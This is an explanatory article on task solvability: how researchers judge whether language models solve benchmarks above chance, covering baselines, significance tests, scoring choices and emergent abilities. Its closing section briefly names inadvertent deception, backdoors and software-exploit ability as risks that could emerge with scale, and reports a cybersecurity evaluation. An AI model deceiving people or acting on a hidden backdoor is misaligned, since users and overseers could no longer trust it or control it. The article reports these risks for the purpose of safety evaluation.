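# Task solvability as a measure of language model capability

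## What it means to say a language model can solve a task

Task solvability is a measure researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can solve a task in this sense if, without first seeing any worked examples, it scores significantly better than guessing would. Its task solvability is the set of tasks it can solve. Larger models tend to solve more tasks than smaller ones, which many researchers have interpreted as a growth in ability, though others dispute this.

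In one question from Social IQA, a test of social and emotional intelligence, Carson was excited to wake up to attend school, and the test-taker must choose the reason. The options are to take the big test, to go to bed early, and just to say hello to a friend, and the answer key marks the friend as correct. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, built the test from 37,588 three-option questions written by online workers. Random guessing gets a third of them right on average, while the people whom Sap and colleagues tested got 84% to 87%. The key is open to argument on some items, perhaps including Carson's, since a big test is also a reason to get up. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024)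 reports plausibility ratings for 125 Social IQA questions. The keyed answer averaged 3.86 and the top-rated option 3.98, so people sometimes preferred an option that the key counts as wrong.

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, put 1,954 such questions to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its best score was 55%, or about 1,075 right answers, while guessing would be expected to get about 651. Luck does not produce a gap that large, so something in the wording must have steered the model towards the correct answers. The score doesn't show whether the model grasped why people act as they do, remembered similar sentences, or picked up on some habit in how the workers phrased correct options.

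### How a language model comes to answer a question

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It may have a lot of knowledge, because knowledge helps with prediction, but its training never required it to help a person who asks a question.

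OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of Internet text, not to carry out the task a user has in mind. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. If a user asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random web page could. InstructGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-3, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

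A prompt is the text a model receives, and the same question can be written as many different prompts. Lu and colleagues found that base models given an ordinary multiple-choice layout tended to continue the quiz by adding more answer options and sometimes whole new questions. They therefore rewrote the prompts as unfinished sentences. One prompt, about a family at an anniversary dinner, listed the possible answers and ended with "but the correct answer is", so that an answer was the natural continuation. With these prompts, the base models were more likely to produce one of the options.

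Instruction tuning addresses the same problem by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses, such as a request to translate "how are you" into Chinese and its translation. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They then trained a model with 137 billion parameters, or weights, on these clusters, each time leaving out one type of task for testing. For example, a model tested on questions about whether one sentence follows from another had not been trained on any such questions during instruction tuning. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples in the prompt.

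A claim that a language model solves a task is incomplete unless it names the version of the model, because developers now derive several products from one base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a base model that was turned into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Improvements in general-purpose AI also increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

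A claim that a language model can solve a task is incomplete without the conditions of the test. A zero-shot prompt contains a question or an instruction but no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates few-shot prompting with a short list of English words and their French equivalents that ends at "cheese", which the model should translate as "fromage". Doing a task by following examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Examples can affect scores considerably. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the model correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with several.

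Despite the word "learning", the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern it already met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reproduces a passage in which GPT-3's developers state that their terms are neutral on this question, which recurs throughout the debate about solved tasks.

A benchmark, such as Social IQA, is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, which lets researchers put the same questions to many models. BIG-Bench collects more than 200 benchmarks from many contributors, including a Social IQA task. In discussions of solvability, a "task" usually means a whole dataset of this kind, so a model can solve Social IQA and still get the question about Carson wrong.

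### The definition and the choices in it

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) defines task solvability as the set of tasks that a model performs significantly above the random baseline in zero-shot tests. The random baseline is the average score from guessing, which is 33.3% on Social IQA. The paper describes the measure as already routine in the field and cites work showing that models solve more tasks as their parameters and training data increase. The definition combines three choices, and a researcher could make any of them differently.

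Chance is a low threshold. Sap and colleagues (2022) cite Social IQA scores of 45% for BIG-G and 73% for PaLM, two large Google models of the time. Both scores are well above chance, which is a third on this test, although they are 28 points apart and people do better than either model. A researcher who wanted to know whether a model could replace a human judge of social situations would set the threshold near 85%. The advantage of using chance is that it means the same thing on every test, which is the score a system would get by guessing. A raw score of 50% is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions but much better than guessing on questions with five options.

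Whether to include examples in a test prompt depends on what should count as help. Lu and colleagues argue that examples act as a form of training on the task, and that success after such training does not show that the model already had the ability. But a test without examples, called a zero-shot test, also requires the model to work out what the questioner wants. In the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues suggest that one reason for GPT-3's weak zero-shot scores is that a prompt without examples may look unlike the text the model trained on. In experiments by Bigoulaeva and colleagues, the base version of LLaMA-2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, stayed close to the random baseline when given no examples.

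That result does not hold for base models in general, because a base model can score well above chance on a bare question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports zero-shot accuracies for four more recent base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects on which guessing gets 25%. The base models score between 56% and 71%, and their instruction-tuned versions score between 57% and 71%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, instruction tuning makes more difference, raising Llama 3.1 from 41% to 58%. These tasks differ from those Bigoulaeva and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures do not show how much base models have improved.

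Much of the older evidence does not meet the zero-shot condition. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compiled the best-known list of tasks that large models perform above chance and small ones do not, but most of the tests behind it were few-shot. A model that could do one of these tasks with examples might have failed it without them.

The remaining choice, counting solved tasks instead of averaging scores, can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take ten tests with three options per question and enough questions to make small differences reliable. One model scores 40% on every test, and the other scores 95% on five and 33%, which is chance, on the rest. The first solves ten tasks with an average of 40%, and the second solves five with an average of 64%. Which is more capable depends on whether breadth or strength matters more to the person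 asking. The count also depends on how test makers divide their material. MMLU is one task if researchers average over its subjects and 57 if they don't. Wei and colleagues' table treats it both ways, as a 57-topic average for GPT-3 and as a group of 30 topics for another model, Chinchilla.

Model developers have their own reasons to prefer averages. Ettinger and colleagues needed to choose between training recipes by testing small models. These models scored at chance on some tasks, and on others their scores differed by no more than the noise. The researchers pooled scores within clusters of related tasks to make small differences easier to see. A count of solved tasks would have helped them little, because it ignores every improvement that leaves a task on the same side of the threshold.

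### Why Lu and colleagues compared solved tasks and not scores

That insensitivity suited Lu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether instruction tuning gives a model something fundamentally different from in-context learning. They compared GPT-J, a base model given five examples per prompt, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model given none. They reasoned that if instruction tuning brought new abilities, the two models should solve largely different tasks.

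GPT-J and Flan-T5-large are hard to compare by score. GPT-J has 6.7 billion parameters and Flan-T5-large has 770 million. GPT-J continues a text from left to right with a single network, whereas Flan-T5-large has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Their training data also differed greatly. Any of these differences could cause a ten-point gap on a test, so the gap would provide little evidence about instruction tuning. Whether a model can solve a task at all is a coarser measure, but Lu and colleagues expected it to reflect the models' underlying abilities more clearly. The same reasoning let them extend the comparison to instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 with more than 200 times as many parameters as Flan-T5-large.

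Using a coarse measure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model can also cross the threshold because of its size. Lu and colleagues attribute GPT-J's advantage on a test of Hindu mythology to its larger size, since the test mostly requires recall. Their comparison also applies the definition loosely, because it compares the set of tasks GPT-J solves with examples to the set another model solves without them.

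### The inference in dispute

The disagreement about solved tasks is over one inference, from "the model scores above chance on a test" to "the model has the ability the test is named after". Lu and colleagues give the example of Social IQA, where researchers see scores well above the baseline and infer that large models understand social situations. Wei and colleagues include Social IQA in their list of emergent abilities, but they mostly write about the ability to perform a task, which a score above chance demonstrates almost by definition. To infer social understanding, one must also assume that a model could not do well on the test by other means.

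Sap and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same test, taking GPT-3's 55% as evidence that it lacks social intelligence. They compared its score with human performance, which was more than 30 points higher, and also examined its errors. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do. It often confused the people in a story in this way, which a score above chance does not reveal.

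An experiment in the original Social IQA paper shows how the inference can fail. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on the test's training questions, and it reached 66% on the development set. When they removed the situation and the question, leaving only the three answer options, the model still scored 45.5%, twelve points above chance. A model can therefore score above chance on this test without reasoning about the people in the situations. The result does not show that zero-shot scores arise the same way, because BERT-large had more than 33,000 training questions from which to pick up regularities in the answers, and a model in a zero-shot test has had no such training unless the questions were in its training data.

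Some researchers broadly accept that solving more tasks shows more capability, and treat each newly solved task as evidence that a model can do something smaller models could not. Lu and colleagues and Bigoulaeva and colleagues reject this inference, arguing that models can solve tasks by extrapolating from their training data and from examples, without the reasoning a person would need. Others argue that a score at chance does not show that a model lacks an ability, because an unsuitable prompt or a lack of further training can hide it. Similarly, OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

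## How a task is scored as solved

To decide whether a model solves a task, researchers write a prompt for each question, get the model's answer, and mark it against the key. They then work out the score expected from guessing and test whether luck could explain the difference between that score and the model's. Each step can reasonably be done in more than one way, and the choices affect which tasks count as solved.

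### Obtaining and marking an answer

The most direct method is to let the model write an answer and then mark it. Lu and colleagues tried this both with and without listing the options in the prompt. Without the list, the replies often had little in common with any option, and they were so hard to mark that the researchers left those runs out of their analysis. A researcher can also label the options a, b and c and ask for a letter. Letters are easy to mark, but the model then has to match each letter to its option as well as work out the answer.

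Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can score its choice among fixed options without having it write an answer. They calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This always produces a choice, even when the model would have written something else. Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log probabilities over the option's tokens, which can change which option is chosen.

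Written answers need a marking rule. Exact matching accepts only the words in the key, so it rejects "the answer is Brahma" if the key has "Brahma". A looser rule, which Lu and colleagues used for letters, accepts any output that contains the right option, but a model can satisfy it by repeating the whole list of options.

For most of their results, Lu and colleagues used a measure called BERTScore accuracy, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues later adopted. BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. It uses a smaller language model to turn each token into a list of numbers, then pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the closeness of the pairs. To get BERTScore accuracy, a program compares the tested model's output with every answer option and takes the most similar option as the model's choice. Lu and colleagues scored answers that are numbers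 or coded strings by exact match instead, because 680 and 686 look alike but only one is right.

BERTScore accuracy treats every output as a choice, even one that does not answer the question. To see how much this mattered, a member of Lu and colleagues' team marked 50 outputs from each of 19 tasks by hand. On Implicatures, the model must say whether an indirect reply means yes or no. For example, "Ma'am, sharks never attack anybody" means no in reply to "But aren't you afraid?" BERTScore accuracy counted 29 of the 50 outputs (58%) as correct because they were closer to the right option than to the wrong one, but only three (6%) gave the right answer. The automatic measure overestimated performance on most tasks, but on Commonsense QA it was 36%, compared with 54% when marked by hand.

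### The random baseline

On a question with k options, a random guess is right with probability 1/k. The random baseline, b, is the average of 1/k over all the questions. A test with 60 two-option questions and 40 four-option questions has a baseline of (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.25)/100, or 40%.

Lu and colleagues estimated their baselines by picking random options several times and averaging the scores. With enough repetitions this gives the same result as the formula, but some of their figures are a few points off. They list baselines of 48% for Implicatures and 54% for Causal judgement beside the hand-marked scores. The formula gives 50% for both because they are yes-no tasks.

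The formula assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often, which models don't necessarily do. If a model answers "no" to everything, its score is the share of questions to which the answer is "no". Some base models tested by Bigoulaeva and colleagues may have scored this way. On Causal judgement, LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B and two of the three runs of LLaMA-2 13B all scored exactly 46.05%. On QNLI, another two-option task, the same four runs all scored 50.56%. Different models would be unlikely to match to two decimal places unless each gave the same answer every time, or the scoring program assigned it one. Always giving the other answer on Causal judgement would have scored about 54%, which would be significantly above chance on a test of 1,000 questions.

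Correcting for chance makes scores on tests with different baselines easier to compare. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. If b is the baseline, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)b, and solving for s gives s = (a − b)/(1 − b). This chance-corrected score is 0 at the baseline and 1 when every answer is right. GPT-3's 55% on Social IQA becomes about a third. The formula is a simplification, since a model may rule out one option and still be unsure about the others.

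When Bigoulaeva and colleagues averaged results across tasks, they subtracted the baseline b but did not divide by 1 − b. This favours tasks with more options, because they have more room above chance. An instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B scored 73.9% on MNLI, which has three options, and 81.6% on StoryCloze, which has two. MNLI is ahead by 41 points to 32 after subtraction alone, but the chance-corrected scores are 0.61 for MNLI and 0.63 for StoryCloze.

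### Testing the difference

Researchers usually treat the baseline as a single number, but as Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out, the score of any particular guesser varies. The number of right answers that guessing produces on n questions follows a binomial distribution. The probability of getting at least c right is the sum, for every i from c to n, of

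C(n, i) × bⁱ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. If this probability, the p-value, is below a threshold that the researchers set in advance, usually 5%, they call the score significantly above chance. The test is one-sided, because only scores above the baseline count towards solvability. If the number of options varies between questions, the formula is approximate and slightly too strict.

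The table gives the lowest score that passes at the 5% level.

| Options per question | 50 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 (64%) | 59 (59%) | 527 (52.7%) |
| 3 | 23 (46%) | 42 (42%) | 359 (35.9%) |
| 4 | 19 (38%) | 33 (33%) | 274 (27.4%) |

A model can therefore solve a long test with a score that would count as guessing on a short one. For example, a model whose true accuracy on four-option questions is 30%, a little better than chance, has about a 14% chance of passing with 50 questions and about a 97% chance with 1,000. Failing a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If this model passes the short test, it has scored at least 38%, well above its true accuracy. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, lists both effects of small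 samples among the problems researchers had already identified.

Their review also identifies the problem that researchers test many hypotheses without adjusting for the number of tests. This matters for task solvability because it counts results over many tasks. Suppose a model guesses on all of 22 tasks, the number Lu and colleagues used, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one task is scored as solved is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tasks, which gives about 0.23%. A model would then need 23 right answers out of 50 on a four-option test instead of 19. The stricter threshold also makes small but real abilities easier to miss, so long tests become more important.

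*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each of its 92 questions presents two proposals, and the right answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 55 questions right (60%). Guessing would do at least that well about 3.8% of the time. The result narrowly met the threshold for counting as solved, since 54 right answers would not have been enough.

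By the usual test, Fable 5 barely solves TASTE, and there are reasons to doubt even that. It was the best of several models, and if ten models all guessed independently, the chance that at least one would get 55 or more is about 32%. The binomial formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but they reuse proposals, some up to ten times. Baig and colleagues give each model's score a margin of roughly ten points either way and report that almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

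Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals had been written for different research questions, agreeing with the researchers 69% of the time. Guessing would do that well only about once in 1,000 tests, so Fable 5 probably has some ability to tell strong proposals from weak ones. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance on the full set of 92 pairs, although both are among the best on general tests of agent tasks.

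### Choosing the best of several prompts

Models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded, so researchers often try several prompts and report the best result. Trying more prompts raises the best score expected by chance. Ten people who each guess on 100 two-option questions will average about 50%, but the best of them will average about 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t guessers. If one guesser has probability p of reaching a score, the chance that at least one of t guessers reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. A score of 59 out of 100 has a p-value of about 4.4% for a single prompt, but about 36% for the best of ten. With ten prompts, the model would need a best score of at least 64 for the p-value to be below 5%.

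To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 BIG-Bench tasks. They put one, two or four worked examples in the prompt and tried up to 200 different sets of examples in each experiment. The best result beat the ordinary baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those, or 22%, it did not beat the average score of the best guesser. On a task about recognising films from emojis, 11 of the 18 results that beat the ordinary baseline failed this second comparison.

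The experiments were few-shot and used compressed versions of the models to make the tasks harder, so the 22% may not carry over to other settings. Beating the best guesser's average is also a fairly weak test, since the best of a group of guessers does so around half the time. On the other hand, the calculation treats every prompt as a new guess. The correction is therefore too strict for a model that gives much the same answers to all of its prompts, because that model has had fewer chances to get lucky.

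Larger tests reduce the problem. With 1,000 two-option questions, the expected best score from random guessing stays below 57.5% even after 10,000 attempts. Researchers can also choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, so that the ordinary baseline applies. Lu and colleagues tried small variations of their prompts to find the best format, so the higher baseline would apply to their results if they chose and tested the prompts on the same questions.

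### Questions without listed options

If a question has no listed options, its baseline can't be calculated from k. A random number is very unlikely to be the answer to a maths problem, so researchers often take the baseline to be zero. But a baseline of exactly zero would mean that a guess is never right, so one lucky answer would be enough to count the task as solved. Suppose that a guess is right once in 1,000 times, perhaps because small round numbers are common answers. A guesser then has about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer right on 100 questions, and about a 73% chance on the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set.

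The 25% baseline that Bigoulaeva and colleagues list for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is hard to explain. It would fit four options per question, but the sample question in Lu and colleagues' paper has five, which would make the baseline 20%. The base version of LLaMA-2 13B scored 0.68%, much less than it would have got by choosing at random among four or five numbers. This suggests that the model had to produce the number itself or failed to answer in the required form.

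A score of 0.68% is about nine right answers. Whether that is significantly above chance depends on how often a guess is right, which nobody knows. If a guess is right once in 1,000 times, nine is significantly above chance, and the task counts as solved even though the model fails more than 99% of the problems. If a guess is right once in 200 times, guessing produces nine or more right answers about a fifth of the time, so the task counts as unsolved. For open-ended questions, it therefore makes more sense to set a useful minimum score than to ask whether a model beats chance.

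SQuAD, a reading test in which the model gives an answer from a passage, has a similar problem. Its score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues list a baseline of 50%, but there is no reason to expect a random phrase from the passage to overlap with the answer that much.

### How scoring changes the set of solved tasks

In Lu and colleagues' main table, the base version of GPT-3 scores above the random baseline on 13 of 22 tasks. The prompts for these results were unfinished sentences, and most tasks were scored by BERTScore accuracy. When they asked the model to answer with letters instead, it was above the baseline on seven tasks. One of these, Codenames, in which the model picks out words related to a given word, was not among the original 13, so at least seven of the original tasks dropped out. The prompt and the marking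 rule changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

In the hand-marked samples, the same 50 outputs per task have both a BERTScore accuracy and a hand-marked score. Of the 19 tasks, 14 are above the listed baseline with BERTScore and 10 with hand marking. Most of these margins are small for samples of 50 questions. In a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, five tasks are significantly above the baseline with BERTScore (Hindu knowledge, Phrase relatedness, Physical intuition, Strange stories and Commonsense QA) and three with hand marking (Hindu knowledge, Physical intuition and Commonsense QA). The number of solved tasks could therefore be 14, 10, five or three, depending on the marking method and whether the margin must be significant. The low counts partly reflect the small samples, and the full tests might well confirm more of the tasks.

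The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as solving a task, as with Strange Stories, a test of whether a model understands the feelings and beliefs of characters in short stories. Lu and colleagues list its baseline as 21%, but their sample question has four options, which would give 25%. The automatic score on the 50-question sample was 34%, which is significantly above 21% but not significantly above 25%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues list a baseline of 50% for the same task, which would be right if they used only yes-no questions, but they don't state which questions they used. In their tests, the base version of LLaMA-2 13B scored 37.6% and an instruction-tuned version scored 50.2%. Neither model solves the task if the baseline is 50%, but both do if it is 25%, since a score of about 32% would be enough on a test of 140 questions, the size that their percentages imply.

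The paper gives two different chance baselines for SNLI. The task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so the baseline should be a third. The table of averages lists 33%, but the tables for individual runs list 50%. The base model's score of 33.9% is at chance by the first figure and far below it by the second.

### Scores below chance

Some scores are too far below chance for luck to explain, even with the right baseline. On CoPA, the model chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event. In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' tests, the base LLaMA-2 13B model scored 34.2%. Their percentages fit a test of 500 questions, which would mean about 171 correct answers. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a billion tests. The same model scored 41.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. A one-sided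 test counts such tasks as unsolved, although a score far below chance contains information that a score at chance does not.

When a model scores poorly, the cause is often the format of its answers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues instruction-tuned Mistral 7B in two ways. The version with ordinary instruction tuning scored 25.4% on SNLI and 1.9% on GSM8K. The other version, which learned to write its own examples along with the answer, scored 88.8% and 53.3%. They found that Mistral tended to add extra text to its answers. Sometimes it printed every option and put a tick emoji beside the one it chose, which a person can easily read but the scoring program misread. Most of the gap between the two versions is therefore probably due to format, and other researchers argue that tests often miss abilities in this way.

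Format explains the CoPA score less completely. BERTScore accuracy assigns even an irrelevant output to one of the options, so irrelevant outputs alone should give a score near 50%. A score of 34% means that the outputs were usually more similar to the wrong option. This could happen, for example, if a base model repeated the event in the question and the wrong options tended to share more words with it. Finding the actual cause would require reading the outputs.

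A model can also score below chance because it consistently follows a wrong rule. In one of Lu and colleagues' questions, the word to rhyme is "cruise" and the options include "disguise" and "crews". A model that went by spelling would choose "disguise", and would score worse than a guesser on a test full of such questions. When there are only two options, a consistently wrong model can be as informative as a right one, because anyone who knows about the error can reverse its answers and turn a score of 30% into 70%.

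The wrong rule may also be a passing stage of training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how models learn to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released saved copies from throughout training, and compared the probabilities of the two names. The score of a version with 160 million parameters began near chance (50%), fell to 31.7% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and later rose to nearly 100%. The model's general ability to predict text kept improving through the low point. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below chance, to an average of 27.7%.

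The low score depended partly on the forced choice between the two names. At the low point, John ranked on average about 15th among the model's most likely next words and Mary about 29th, so the model would usually have produced some other word if it had been writing freely.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to certain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Early in training, some heads copied the repeated name, John, to the end of the sentence, which made that name more likely. When they replaced these heads' outputs with an average from sentences that did not repeat a name, the model's preference moved towards Mary. Another head, which lowers the probability of the repeated name in the fully trained model, hardly did so at this stage. Giving the early model this head's later weights produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that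 training eventually brought, depending on model size.

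## The view that solving more tasks shows more capability

People who treat solved tasks as a sign of capability point out that nobody teaches a base model to spot irony, unscramble words or match Swahili proverbs to English ones. If the model still does better than chance at such a task, something it learned to predict text must also help with the task, and in that sense it has learned something general.

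Solving one task is weak evidence of capability, because the model may have exploited a quirk in the questions, as BERT-large did with Social IQA's answer options. The evidence gets stronger as the tasks become more numerous and varied, since recognizing how online workers phrase answer options doesn't help a model with three-digit subtraction. A model would need many separate tricks to beat chance on a hundred tests by different authors, so the simpler explanation is that it has knowledge and skills that many tasks require. Supporters see breadth as the best available sign of how much a model has learned, since any single test covers only a small part of what people want from a general-purpose system.

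The argument assumes that the tasks were new to the model, which is hard to establish when the training data includes much of the public web. Critics think that models solve a wide range of tasks because their training data covers a wide range of material.

### From GPT-2 to PaLM

OpenAI brought zero-shot testing to wide attention in 2019 with GPT-2, which set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. Those datasets mostly test how well a model predicts words, which GPT-2 was trained to do. Its result on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, is better evidence of general capability. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the dataset's 127,000 training examples.

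In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest model set new records on TriviaQA and on PiQA, a test of physical common sense, given only examples in the prompt. Until then, the best systems had usually been trained for a particular task. In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues describe the shift to general-purpose models as partly sociological, because researchers began to expect one model to handle many tasks.

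In the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues were more careful than most about what counts as an unseen task. Some earlier researchers called a dataset unseen if the model had not trained on it, even if the model had trained on a similar one. Wei and colleagues left the whole type of task they were testing out of the training data, and in some cases closely related types too. For example, they left out paraphrase detection when they tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another.

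Adding more types of task to FLAN's instruction tuning improved its average score on the types left out, as one would expect if the model was learning to follow instructions in general, although sentiment analysis contributed little. FLAN without examples in its prompt beat GPT-3 with examples on ten datasets. However, on seven common-sense and pronoun-resolution tasks written as sentences to complete, FLAN improved on its base model in only three, probably because an instruction adds little to an unfinished sentence. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen types of task. Those types were left out only during instruction tuning, and the base model had already trained on web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia, which may have included similar material.

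In all three projects, developers compared scores with those of other systems rather than relying mainly on a count of tasks above chance. Counting became more natural in 2022, when researchers could use the BIG-Bench collection and Google released results for PaLM. The largest version of PaLM has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with size in GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model.

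| How scores changed with model size | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved steadily | 58 |
| Near chance in small models, well above it in larger GPT-3 or LaMDA models | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 |
| At chance in every model | 45 |
| Other patterns, or too little data | 40 |

Excluding the last row, PaLM raised the total from 83 to 125 if all the steadily improving tasks count as solved. These are not counts of solvability in the strict sense. Two of the researchers classified the tasks by hand without requiring a significance test, and they acknowledged that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement.

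A higher count of solved tasks can reflect better training as well as a bigger model. Jason Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists which version of PaLM first solved each of the 42 tasks. For 17 of them, it was a version with 8 billion or 62 billion parameters, which is smaller than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models that had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into separate digits.

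### Emergent abilities and the case of Word in Context

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They mostly measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. On a graph of score against compute, an emergent ability appears as a flat line near chance followed by a rise. The flat part alone gives no reason to expect the rise.

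The scale at which performance rises varies between model families. GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition and subtraction at about 2 × 10²² training operations, with 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA needed about 10²³ and 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat the threshold as fixed for a given task, and expected better data and training methods to lower it.

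An instructive example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, scored at chance. So did DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with nearly twice as many. GPT-3's developers suspected that a model that reads only from left to right may struggle to compare two sentences, and they proposed training one of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right. Its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did not solve the task either, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, scored clearly above chance.

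Supporters of the view see this case as a warning against treating a score at chance as a permanent limit. Experts had a plausible explanation for the failure, but a larger model of the same general kind succeeded. That success doesn't prove the experts were wrong about the design, since a two-way model might have solved the task with far less compute. GPT-3 also scored about 55% on the development questions when given several examples, but the advantage disappeared on the test questions.

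Most of these results are few-shot, including the BIG-Bench results that Wei and colleagues plot, which used two worked examples in each prompt. The number of tasks solved zero-shot probably rises with model size too, but these results can't show by how much.

Jason Wei's list of 137 abilities consists of 125 tasks and 12 techniques that help only models above a certain size, such as having a model write out its reasoning. MMLU accounts for 51 of the tasks because Wei counted its subjects separately. Counting MMLU once would shorten the list to 87 entries. Wei concluded that further scaling would unlock more abilities, a prospect he found "super exciting". In their paper, he and his colleagues were more cautious, writing that some abilities may never emerge and that others may level off before they become useful.

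The paper described the 45 BIG-Bench tasks that no model could do as prime candidates for future emergence. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98.5% on it. The questions and conditions differ from those in BIG-Bench, but the improvement is far too large for that to matter much. The forecast that models would go on to solve such tasks was right in this case, but developers have changed their training methods a good deal since 2022, so scale alone may not explain the improvement.

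### Why unpredictable abilities matter for safety

A developer planning a large model usually trains small ones first and extrapolates from their results. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as compute increases, but it would not work for an ability on which every small model scores no better than chance. If that ability were harmful, such as writing working attacks on software, the developer would discover it only after training the large model, possibly from its users.

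Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They listed inadvertent deception, harmful content and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) among the risks that might emerge with scale. They also noted that a risk can grow gradually with model size. For instance, larger models memorise more of their training data, which can expose private text.

If abilities do arrive in jumps, a developer can't rely on forecasts and has to test each new model before release, including for abilities that its predecessor lacked. Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or a product of how tests are scored. But even a steady rise can be hard to prepare for if it is fast. OpenAI built a test of whether models could exploit software flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, scored 5.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI placed Astra above the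 "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Two models are too few to show whether a trend would have predicted the increase.

### Two difficult tests in 2025 and 2026

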